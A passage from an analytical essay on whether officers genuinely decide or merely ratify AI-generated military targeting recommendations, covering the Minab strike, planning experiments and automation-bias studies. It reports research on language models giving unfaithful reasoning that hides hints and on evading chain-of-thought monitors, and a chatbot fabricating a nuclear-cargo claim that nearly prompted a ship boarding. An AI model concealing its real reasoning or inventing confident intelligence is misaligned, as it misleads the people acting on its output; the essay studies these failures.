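Hegseth's cuts had also left fewer people to check targets. His department shrank its civilian harm mitigation teams, which map where civilians are and suggest less risky ways to strike, by about 90 percent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though Straight Arrow News reports that the command later refilled a handful of posts. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the error.

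None of this establishes that AI caused the strike. The wrong label was in the database before Maven processed it, and a slower staff working from the same record could have made the same mistake. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The officials named overreliance on AI as one cause, alongside old data, haste and the staff cuts. The public knows their account mainly from one Bloomberg investigation, which other outlets repeat, so the number of articles adds little confirmation.

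The Pentagon has not published its full findings on the Iran school strike. A preliminary review had concluded by early March that the United States was probably responsible, and officials said in September that the full report had been nearly complete for months. In October, people familiar with the matter said that Pentagon leaders planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon responded that the investigation was ongoing. It had still not named the causes by 22 November, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

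A United Nations fact-finding mission published its conclusions in September. It found that US forces had not taken every feasible step to confirm that they were hitting a military target, and it considered this worse than negligence, the Los Angeles Times reports. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission saw reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, specifically an indiscriminate attack. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

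After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. The War on the Rocks essay recommends going further and using AI to test each targeting recommendation continuously against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. Such tools could shorten a proper check, but they could also strengthen the expectation, which officials criticised at Central Command, that the software will catch whatever is wrong. If CNN's sources are right, commanders had already been warned about old data and went ahead anyway, so more warnings will help only if someone has time to follow them up.

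### Fast experts and slow formalities

One objection to the time test is that trained people can decide well in seconds, as research on rapid expert decisions suggests. Keating mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false and did not pass it on to his superiors. Petrov was right, even though he had to decide under an inherent deadline.

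Experience shortens the time a case requires. An officer who has watched a town for months has done much of the checking before a target there is nominated. But even an expert needs evidence to examine. An imagery specialist might recognise a school almost at once from its painted walls and football pitch, but could not do so from a database entry that called the building a Revolutionary Guard facility.

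Amoroso and colleagues draw a further reason for caution from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Under time pressure, people rely on quick, automatic thinking, treat the information in front of them as all there is, and stay close to the first answer they are given. When a machine generates the list of targets, that first answer is the machine's. Amoroso and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation and did not test it on targeting staff, but it suggests that a fast judgment deserves less trust when it agrees with the machine than when it goes against it, as Petrov's did.

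The opposite objection is that a long review can still be inadequate. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that people reviewed the building at the Minab site again in the years after 2019, but no one corrected the main database. Spending more time on the same record would have confirmed the same mistake. Similarly, a judge can keep a warrant application for an hour and then sign it unread.

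This objection is correct. Too little time is good evidence that an approver did not assess the whole case, unless they already knew the relevant facts, but enough time does not show that they did assess it, so a fixed minimum time is a weak rule. Amoroso and colleagues want systems that slow people down at high-stakes points, which would help officers who want to look more closely. But if the invented cell required 15 minutes per nomination, the officer who signs everything could open a case, wait 15 minutes and sign.

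## Could the commander have produced a different option?

An approver with plenty of time may still have only two choices, accepting the software's proposal or doing nothing. The alternatives test is whether the approver could have reached a third option. This matters because a right to refuse only helps against proposals that are worse than doing nothing, and many poor proposals are better than doing nothing.

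### Why a veto may not be enough

The standard model of this problem comes from local referendums on public spending. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, describe an official, such as a school superintendent, who proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a fallback set by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no money at all. The official is the agenda setter, the only person who may make a proposal. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the official knows what voters want and prefers the largest possible budget, and so proposes the largest one that at least half the voters like no less than the fallback.

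A worse fallback therefore lets the official get more. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. Voters will approve a more expensive new bridge if the old one is in worse condition. If the old one is bad enough, they will approve a bridge that costs more than any of them wanted.

A commander who can only approve or refuse is in a similar position. Suppose a line represents how much force to use, with the commander's ideal at 0, inaction at -4 and the machine's option at +3. The commander prefers whichever option is closer to 0, and so accepts +3 over inaction. If the staff can offer +1, the commander takes that instead. The table shows how the result changes with the options.

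| Options | Commander's choice | Distance from ideal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inaction at -4, machine at +3 | +3 | 3 |
| The same, plus a staff option at +1 | +1 | 1 |
| The same, plus a staff option at +3.5 | +3 | 3 |
| Inaction at -4, machine at +3, +3.5 and +5 | +3 | 3 |
| Inaction at -2, machine at +3 | Inaction | 2 |

The value of independence therefore depends on how good the alternative is. In this example, a staff option at distance *d* from the ideal brings the result closer by 3 - *d* if *d* is less than 3, and otherwise changes nothing. Extra options from the machine don't help if they are all further away. The veto is weakest when inaction looks disastrous, as it did to the Patriot crew that thought a missile was coming at their battery. If inaction were at -10, the commander would accept anything up to +10.

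The commander who accepts +3 has still made a substantive decision, because he or she would have refused a proposal at +5. But the commander decided only whether +3 was better than nothing. The alternatives test therefore measures how much there was to decide, not whether the commander was paying attention.

The model fits software imperfectly, because a superintendent may want a large budget but a targeting program has no desire for a large strike. The program's scoring rule might still value destroyed equipment more than the commander does, and its proposals would then favor larger strikes without anyone intending it. In the model, voters also know exactly what they are being offered, while a commander may think a plan is at +3 when it is really at +6, which is worse than doing nothing.

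Outside the model, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that controlling the agenda can sometimes be enough to control what a group decides, though the limits of that power were still unknown. Romer and Rosenthal also left open whether competition to make proposals would restore the outcome voters want or leave the agenda setter with some of the advantage.

### How a staff develops options

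Armies have long tried to give commanders more than one proposal. The US Army's planning method starts with receiving and analysing a mission. The staff then develops, war-games and compares courses of action (candidate plans), the commander approves one, and the staff writes the order. According to the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), the staff develops a course of action by comparing the strength of the two sides, brainstorming options, working out what forces each would need and describing how those forces would accomplish the mission. It then briefs the commander, who can keep the options, change them or reject them all, in which case the staff starts again.

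In the war game, planners go through each critical event as an action, the enemy's reaction and their own counteraction. They record strengths and weaknesses as they appear and compare the plans only afterwards. The handbook tells them not to defend a plan just because they wrote it.

A human staff also sets the agenda, so a commander who receives its plans can have the same problem. The handbook warns against preparing one good course of action among several "throwaway COAs", which is the staff's equivalent of a machine offering +3, +3.5 and +5. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* requires courses of action to differ from each other and to address all the tasks. Army commanders also issue guidance before the staff starts and analyze the mission themselves while the staff does its own analysis, which gives them something to compare the staff's work with.

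Software could take over much of this process. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes using a language model to extract the objectives and tasks, including implied ones, from the higher unit's order. Other software would analyse the enemy and terrain, derive several feasible courses of action and score them in a simulated war game. The paper describes mission analysis as the stage that needs the most precision, since a mistake there makes flawed plans much more likely. Such a mistake would also affect every option. If the software misread the objective, the commander could receive five different plans for the wrong task, each scored on how well it achieved that task.

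### Fast options and workable options

In the second of the US Air Force's DASH experiments, people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and software produced ten in about eight seconds, though not all of the software's plans would have worked (Breaking Defense, 2025). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem, with accuracy on a par with people. No commander can compare 300 plans, so someone or something has to choose the few that reach the screen, and whoever controls that choice determines which options the commander considers.

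The software did better in the third experiment. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account by Henley, reports that the systems produced options in under a minute and that 97 percent of the best system's options were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their options were viable. This compares the best machine with typical human performance, and Breaking Defense (2026) similarly says that "at least one" of the algorithms made fewer errors than the humans. The simulation also had no proper weather model, so staff introduced problems such as closed airfields by hand.

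These results count against relying on the staff for an alternative, because a plan that can't work doesn't give the commander a real option at +1. But a viable plan may still not be what the commander wants, and a hundred viable plans could all be at +3.

The participants could also amend a proposal instead of just accepting or refusing it. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a US operator, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point to build from. The power to amend is much stronger than a veto, and Romer and Rosenthal's voters did not have it. How much it helps depends on whether people rework the plan or only tidy it up. An operator who starts from +3 might stop at +2, without considering the plan at 0 that they might have come up with from a blank map.

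### Recording a human answer first

One safeguard is to record the human's answer before showing the machine's. In the usual experimental version, which psychologists call a judge-advisor system, the participant answers, sees the advice and then gives a final answer, so researchers can see what the advice changed. In the invented targeting cell, an officer could look at the imagery and enter "launcher", "tanker" or "cannot tell" before the software's label appeared.

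"Cannot tell" may be the most useful of the three answers. In experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants withheld judgment about 35 percent of the time without AI advice and about 1 percent of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7 percent, though it also made them more willing to override the advice and more often correct when they had it. An officer who sees the machine's label first may therefore never notice that the imagery alone would have left the question open. Recording the officer's answer before showing the label would preserve that doubt, but the experiments don't show whether officers would act on it after seeing the label.

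When answers are numbers, researchers measure the influence of advice with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer - first answer) / (advice - first answer)

Suppose a planner estimates that a river crossing will take 10 hours, the software estimates 6, and the planner settles on 7. The weight is (7 - 10) / (6 - 10), or 0.75, because the planner moved three-quarters of the way to the software's estimate. A weight of 0 means that the planner ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the planner adopted it in full. The weight is undefined when the planner's first estimate equals the software's, and it can be misleadingly large when the two are close. If the software had estimated 9.9 hours and the planner had settled on 9.5, the weight would be 5.

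*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind. Participants made a forecast, saw a recommendation from an "enterprise" AI, a "personal" AI or a human expert, and then made a final forecast. The researchers dropped cases where the advice was within five units of the first forecast and limited the remaining weights of advice to between 0 and 1. The average weight was then 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert. They also fitted a single weight to all the forecasts for each source, which gave 0.55 for the personal AI and the human expert, and 0.65 for the enterprise AI. The same people can therefore appear to move less or more than halfway towards the advice, depending on the calculation.

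In other rounds, participants saw recommendations from both AIs. The fitted weights were 0.37 for the enterprise AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for the participant's own first forecast. If the weights in the single-source rounds also add up to one, participants also gave their own forecast a weight of 0.35 when they saw only the enterprise AI. Adding the personal AI seems to have reduced the enterprise AI's influence but not the participant's, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use one source to check another. The comparison is rough because the rounds were separate.

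These figures describe how people revise an answer they have already given. Researchers would need a comparison group who saw the advice immediately to find out whether answering first makes people rely less on the machine. The participants were also making forecasts, with nobody's life at stake. Even a reliable weight would not identify ratification by itself. An officer who moves all the way to good advice and ignores bad advice is assessing it, but one who always moves 0.75 of the way, regardless of the advice's quality, is not assessing it.

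*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) recorded participants' yes-or-no predictions and confidence ratings before and after they received advice from several AIs. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) also recorded choices and confidence first, but had the AI withhold advice on some tasks. Plans are harder to score than forecasts, but a headquarters could borrow both ideas by having the commander write down a preferred plan and a level of confidence before seeing the software's options, and by leaving the software out of some cases.

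The main drawback is time. People in the second DASH experiment averaged about five minutes per course of action, and even at that pace a headquarters can't write one before every machine proposal in a fast campaign. A rough sketch might be enough to show that a different approach exists. For a single nomination, the officer only has to enter a label, which should take much less time.

### Independent people and independent evidence

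Another safeguard is a separate team. The closest support comes from US Army trainers who watch divisions plan in large exercises. Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, recommends that the team that writes a plan brief it face to face to another team that will refine it, because the second team will ask questions and notice necessary changes that the first can no longer see after days on the same problem. This is a professional observation, and Harrell gives no counts of what second teams caught. The second team also starts from the first team's plan, so it is better placed to improve that plan than to think of a different one.

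A devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against a plan, and a red team, which attacks it as an enemy might, should make it harder for a staff to agree too easily. The case for using them against machine-made plans rests more on reasoning than on trials. In the model, if a critic persuades the commander to reject the machine's plan at +3 and nobody has another, the result is inaction at -4. That is an improvement only if the critic has shown that the machine's plan is worse than it looked, so a critic who can offer an alternative is more useful.

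Independent people may think of other options, but they need separate evidence to find an error in a record they all rely on. The Patriot crews who reassured one another before the F/A-18 shootdown probably shared such an error. A red team working from the database that misclassified the Minab school as a Revolutionary Guard facility would have argued about how to attack it.

In the invented cell, if all 24 mislabeled objects come from one faulty database, a second team that trusts the same database will miss all 24. Suppose instead that analysts check the 480 nominations against a separate source that is wrong 5 percent of the time, and that its errors are independent of the database's. They would dispute about 23 of the 24 wrong nominations and about 23 of the 456 valid ones, and the officers could then spend their time on those 46 cases. In practice the errors would probably overlap somewhat,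 since a tanker that looks like a launcher from a drone may also look like one from a satellite.

Separate evidence is not enough either if the same officer reads it after seeing the machine's answer, because the answer may influence what the officer sees in the evidence. The officer should read the evidence first or give it to someone who has not seen the machine's answer.

People and software may make different mistakes. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs, reports that human and AI judgments in its setting were related but not highly correlated. When two advisers often disagree, each is more likely to know something the other does not, though one may simply be worse. The paper also re-examines data that Vodrahalli and colleagues published in 2022, in which participants revised their answers in much the same way whether equivalent advice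 was labelled as coming from a human or an AI. If officers behave similarly, replacing the machine's proposal with a human team's will not make them more critical, so any benefit must come from what the team knows or proposes.

### Commanders who consider only one option

The main objection to the alternatives test comes from research on experienced decision-makers. Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders and others about urgent decisions. The interviewees rarely compared options side by side. They recognised a familiar kind of situation, thought of one action and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the action or moved on to another. Klein called these recognition-primed decisions.

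Intuitive decision-making has support within the US Army. The foreword to William Duggan's monograph, which tries to reconcile intuition with the Army's formal planning method, says that departing from formal methods increasingly seems to be the mark of an effective commander. Klein's fire commanders made real decisions but would fail a test that required two or three written options. A staff could pass the same test by adding two throwaway plans to the one it wanted.

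This is a good objection to requiring a list, but it only partly applies to machine-framed options. Klein's commanders used their own experience to think of an action, imagined carrying it out, and could think of another if the first one failed. A commander who receives a proposal from software does only the imagining, which may expose a plan that will not work but is less likely to reveal that a better one exists. Fire commanders also see fairly soon whether the fire goes out, while an officer who approves distant strikes may never learn who was in the building, and so may learn much less from years of experience.

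The test should therefore be whether the commander could generate an alternative, not whether the commander usually does. An examiner could remove the software's proposal and ask the commander and staff for one workable plan, using the time and information they would really have. To count, the plan should differ from the machine's in a way that matters, and the available units must be able to carry it out. A commander who passes may accept most machine proposals without drawing up anything else, as Klein's experts went with their first idea.

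Being able to produce a different option shows only that the commander had an alternative, not that he or she considered it before a particular strike. A commander without an alternative may still have good reason to doubt the machine's proposal, especially if its reasoning can be inspected, and can still choose between accepting it and doing nothing. Formal models of authority in organisations also treat the ability to find a better option as a source of real influence.

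### When planners lose the skill

Units can lose the ability to produce alternatives, and the US Army worried about this well before it had AI planners. In 2015 the Center for Army Lessons Learned reported that trainers had seen a "significant loss" in units' ability to plan in detail over the previous decade. Units short of time skipped steps, and in Iraq and Afghanistan some planned with storyboards that lacked the detail commanders needed. The problem persists. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, stresses that staffs need time and training to master the method. Scott (2024), in *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)*, says that inexperienced battalion staffs typically leave the planning to one primary planner.

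Harrell found that in most of the large exercises, divisions did not war-game their courses of action, even though some divisions are authorised more than 580 staff. He blames confused processes and the way divisions assign their planners. None of these accounts measures the effect of AI on planning skill, and the earliest predates today's systems. But they suggest that if software took over developing options, many headquarters would already be weak at it.

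Software could strengthen or weaken a staff's ability to produce its own options. If it drafts plans in seconds, planners might have time for the war-gaming they now skip, and criticising many machine-made plans could teach them something. But they would get less practice at starting from an order and a map, which they would have to do if the software failed or its proposals were poor. Each busy headquarters would also have good reason to use the faster tool today, even if the combined effect over several years was that staffs could no longer plan without it.

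The effect would be hard to see from approvals alone. Suppose a staff's best option slips from +1 to +2 and then to +3.5, where lower is better, as its planners lose practice, while the machine's stays at +3. The commander takes the staff's plan in the first two cases and the machine's in the third, with the same right of refusal throughout. The log would show that the headquarters had come to prefer the machine, which could equally mean that the machine had improved. Regular exercises in which the staff plans without the machine could show which explanation is right, and would also give planners some of the practice they had lost.

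## Must the commander understand the machine's reasoning?

A commander with no better plan may still have good reason to refuse the machine's plan if he or she can find a fault in what it is based on. Understanding is therefore one of the six tests, but people who call for it often don't specify what the commander should understand. They could mean at least four different things.

### Four things to understand

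Suppose the software in the invented cell nominates a long vehicle parked beside a grain store. The screen shows the label "missile launcher", a score of 0.91 and a proposed bomb. Four people each know something about this nomination.

| What the person understands | Example | What the same person may not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the model computes | An engineer can describe how the network turns pixels into a score | Whether this vehicle carries a missile tube |
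| Which evidence supports this output | An imagery analyst can see a long tube on the vehicle in two drone images | How often the software takes a tanker for a launcher |
| Where the system tends to fail | A tester knows that it confuses tankers with launchers when the camera is directly overhead | Whether anybody sleeps in the grain store |
| What the proposed action will do | A weapons planner knows that the bomb would bring down the grain store | Why the software picked this vehicle |

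Each of the four could know nothing of what the other three know. The engineer knows the most about AI but may be the least useful person to ask whether to strike.

It was once more realistic to demand that a commander understand how the system computes. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stop Saying "AI"* that early decision support systems relied on intricate decision trees. A patient officer could in principle have traced a recommendation back through the rules. Developers now train many systems on large amounts of data instead. An engineer can explain how such a system works in general, but often can't say why it gave a particular vehicle a particular label.

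### Deference and reliability

On a strict view, an officer who approves a recommendation without examining the reasons for it is deferring, however sensible that may be. An officer who can't inspect the grounds for calling the vehicle a launcher will give the same answer whether those grounds are good or bad, and so ratifies that claim. In line with this view, Article 36 demanded in 2013 that operators know why any specific object had become a target.

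If relying on unexamined reasons always rules out deciding, then hardly any general has made a major decision. Commanders act on weather forecasts, engineers' verdicts about bridges and radar readings, and few could explain how any of these were produced.

The rival view is that commanders may rely on a source with a good record on that kind of question, and that they decide by choosing which sources to trust and when. Wood and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Fritz that defends deferring to decision support systems under certain conditions. An officer who trusts the software because it is right 95 percent of the time, and would stop approving if that fell to 70 percent, is using judgment. But the officer has judged the software, not the vehicle, and so is still ratifying this particular strike.

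A general record can also be a poor guide to a particular case. Suppose testers have found that the invented cell's software, which is wrong 5 percent of the time overall, is wrong 30 percent of the time when the camera is directly overhead, and that 60 of the 480 nominations are based on such images. Those 60 would contain about 18 of the 24 errors, and the other 420 would contain about 6.

If the officers know only the average, they will spread their 192 full reviews evenly and catch about 40 percent of the errors, as before. If they know about the overhead images, they can review those 60 first, spend the other 132 reviews on the rest, and catch about 20 of the 24 errors, or 83 percent, in the same working hours. They do not need to know how the network computes to do this.

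This works because the software has a fixed task that testers can score. It is much harder with a chatbot that analysts ask about a ship's cargo one hour and a militia's finances the next. Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to another. The same is true of evidence that a system is reliable, so a good record at recognising vehicles is no reason to trust a chatbot's account of a cargo.

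### Comparison with an intelligence officer

The best argument for the reliability view is that commanders have always relied on intelligence officers, whose brains they can't inspect either. But commanders can question these officers, hold them responsible, and get to know them over time.

Questioning helps most when it leads to something the commander can check. If an officer reports a launcher, the commander can ask whether the officer saw the tube personally and what else the vehicle might be. According to Wood and colleagues, Palantir claims that users of MetaConstellation, its platform for combining data from satellites, radars and other sensors, can also ask the software in plain English to clarify its outputs.

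People are sometimes wrong about the reasons for their own judgments. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, yet nobody gave position as a reason. An intelligence officer may be just as mistaken about what produced a judgment, but the officer's explanation is still useful if it directs the commander to an image or a document.

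An officer and a program differ more clearly in responsibility. An officer can lose a career over a careless report and so has a reason to mention doubts. A program has nothing to lose, so someone else must answer for its output, such as the analyst who passes it on. That person's endorsement is useful only if he or she has checked the output.

A program's reliability may be easier to learn than an officer's. A commander might learn over a year that one officer exaggerates, but officers move to new posts. Testers can run a program on thousands of cases with known answers, though an update can change the program overnight and make those results out of date.

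Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't brief the uncertainty behind their data or even question where it came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources. The comparison with human advisers therefore justifies trusting software only when somebody can still trace its claims to their sources, as a good officer would.

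### What explanations do to people's judgment

Designers often respond to the demand for understanding by putting an explanation on the screen, but people may take the explanation as a reason to agree without checking it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reported an early example. Participants classified the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether or not these were correct.

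Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues found much the same with language models in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Their 308 participants answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or its explanation contained inconsistencies.

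Explanations can raise officers' overall accuracy and still lead them to approve more wrong strikes, which a researcher who reports only overall accuracy would miss. In an invented example, officers accept 90 percent of the cell's valid nominations and 60 percent of its wrong ones without explanations, and 95 and 75 percent with them. With explanations, they would make the right call on about 439 nominations instead of 420, but they would also approve 18 wrong strikes instead of about 14.

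Explanations can also help, mainly when they make checking easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard, because following a marked route took much less effort than finding one. They did not help when they were hard to check. Similarly, for the vehicle by the grain store, an enlarged picture of the supposed missile tube would be easier to check than a paragraph about why the vehicle resembles a launcher.

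General knowledge of AI is not a simple solution either. Horowitz and Kahn (2024, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were prone to automation bias, but this levelled off among those with the most knowledge. A short course on how neural networks work could therefore make some officers trust the software too much.

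Two papers from early 2026 add to the concern about language models, though neither seems to have tested explanations specifically. According to Defense One (2026), Wharton researchers found that users spent less and less time scrutinising results and relied on AI even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that chatbots' flattery gave people false confidence.

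The explanation experiments tested members of the public, who had far less at stake than an officer approving a strike. Trained officers might be more critical, or a crowded queue might make them less so. The direction of the results is still a good reason to measure how explanations change officers' responses to wrong advice before counting them as a safeguard.

### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

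The reasons a language model gives for an answer may not be what produced it. The model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation describes the computation behind the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it does.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one.

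The mismatch was harmless there because the answer was right. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), another Anthropic paper, by Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, tested a case closer to an approver's problem. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and selected the cases where the model changed its answer to match. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 only 39 percent. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign that a hint had prompted it.

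An analyst could cause the same thing by accident. If the analyst asks whether a cargo might be nuclear, the suspicion in the question may influence the machine's answer, even though only the cargo documents appear in its stated reasons.

How often models give unfaithful explanations varies a lot. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The paper puts the rate of such rationalisation at 13 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model usually left the hints out of its explanations, so a low rate on one test does not establish that a model's explanations are faithful in general.

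Written reasoning also appears to be more informative on hard problems. Emmons, Jenner, Elson and colleagues argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that a model can't easily conceal what it is doing when it has to reason in writing to solve a problem. All these results concern models from 2025 or earlier, and the rates for current models may well differ.

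An explanation that misstates how the model reached its label can still help the approving officer, who mainly needs to know whether the target is a launcher. If the explanation mentions a tube on the vehicle, the officer can look for it, and finding one supports the label whatever the model actually computed. The officer should treat the stated reason as something to check. It becomes dangerous when it refers to something the officer can't see, because the officer can then judge it only by how plausible it sounds. Testers have a greater need to know the real cause, because they have to predict where the system will go wrong next.

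### The Chinese ship

The US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026, in a case that shows how an approver can lose sight of the evidence. CNN published the story on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Other outlets mostly retell it, and it rests on four anonymous sources, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026).

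An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, the kind of document commanders are used to trusting, and circulated it. Officials didn't examine the report closely until shortly before the planned boarding, when they discovered that a chatbot had identified the cargo.

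Until that late check, the officers who prepared the boarding seem not to have understood the evidence. They had a conclusion about the cargo in a familiar format that looked like a human analyst's work, and they apparently did not know that it came from a chatbot. They therefore could not apply anything they knew about where such systems fail, such as the fact that chatbots invent things. Knowing how a language model computes would have helped little, since they still would not have known what was on the ship.

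The officers' grasp of the consequences is harder to judge. One source said the false report "almost started a war", but that is hindsight. The officers may have fully understood the danger and thought that nuclear components justified it. If so, better judgment about the risk would not have corrected their false belief that the cargo contained nuclear components.

The analyst's position was different, because he or she had the intelligence on the manifest and could presumably have compared it with the chatbot's answer. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* points out that it is unclear whether the analyst knew the chatbot had misread the cargo, or what checks anyone applied before the report reached the people planning the boarding. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.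 Without the analyst's question and the chatbot's full answer, outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot invented a fact, misread a real document or followed a suggestion in the question.

It is also unclear how officials found the error. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* reports that they went back to the original data and found inconsistencies in the identification, but other accounts of the CNN story lack this detail. If it is right, the original data was enough to expose the mistake, and checking it earlier would probably have prevented the episode. An earlier check might not have worked if officials were instead alerted by luck or by separate intelligence.

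According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, one of CNN's sources said similar fabrications had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community since AI tools spread. Several said younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough questioning. Nobody has published a count of such errors, so it is impossible to say whether AI has made false reports more common.

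### Who needs to understand what

The arguments do not support requiring commanders to understand how a model computes. Engineers need that knowledge to repair the system, and testers can use it to look for failures, but an approver can learn little from it about a particular target. The strict view is right, though, that if a strike depends on one claim, such as that the vehicle is a launcher, someone who can refuse the strike, or whom the approver can question, has to see the evidence for that claim. The approver can delegate checking the evidence to an imagery analyst, as commanders always have, but should know whether the analyst examined the image or only passed on the label.

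Approvers also need to know where the system tends to fail, in terms they can apply to the nomination on the screen. A warning that launcher labels from overhead images are unreliable is more useful to them than an average error rate. Testers have to find these patterns, and someone has to tell the approvers about them, which nobody did for the Patriot crews before 2003.

Above all, the approver needs to understand personally what the action will do. A weapons planner can estimate that bombing a launcher would also destroy the grain store beside it, but the commander decides whether destroying the launcher is worth a village's winter food. An approver who knows the launcher is real but not what stands beside it cannot make that decision.

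Analysts who use chatbots have their own duty to keep the source of each claim visible to the people who will act on it. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that intelligence experts told CNN the United States has no single set of standards for verifying what these tools produce. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have asked for inspectors general to investigate the ship case and the Minab strike. The senators wrote that professional standards should ensure that no intelligence product in circulation contains AI-generated errors.

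No reviewer could guarantee that, any more than for human errors. A more practical rule would require each report to mark the claims that came from a chatbot and name who checked them against the original documents. In the ship case, the officers planning the boarding would then have known from the start which claim to question and whom to ask about it.

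## Could the officer have refused or delayed?

An officer who finds a fault in a recommendation must also be able to act on that finding. Most procedures formally grant a right to refuse, so an investigator has to examine the conditions that make the right usable in practice.

### Five parts of a practical refusal

To refuse or delay, an officer needs a working control, the time and authority to use it, a tolerable fallback and protection from penalty. The table shows how each could be missing in the invented targeting cell, even though the cell's written procedure lets approvers reject any nomination.

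| Part | How it can be missing |
| --- | --- |
| Working control | The "reject" button only clears the officer's screen, and the software sends the nomination to a colleague |
| Time | The refusal reaches the aircraft after it has released the bomb |
| Authority | The officer may reject a blurred image but needs a colonel's consent to reject anything else |
| Tolerable fallback | The unit will lose track of the supposed launcher, which may then fire on a town |
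| Protection from penalty | The officer's superior counts refusals at the yearly appraisal |

Strength in one part of an officer's ability to refuse or delay does not make up for a gap in another. A well-designed button for refusing or delaying is no use to an officer who expects to lose a promotion for pressing it. Delaying is often easier than refusing, because the fallback has to be tolerable only for the length of the delay.

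Engineers can test the control and the timing, and lawyers can read the rules on authority. Penalties for refusing are harder to find, since few headquarters would write down that officers must not refuse. An investigator could compare the careers of officers who refused often with those of officers who seldom did, or check which figures commanders raised at meetings.

### What silence authorises

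Suppose each of the four approvers in the cell leaves the desk for half an hour and nobody takes over. At one nomination per approver every six minutes, 20 nominations come up while they are away. At the cell's usual error rate, one of the 20 is wrong.

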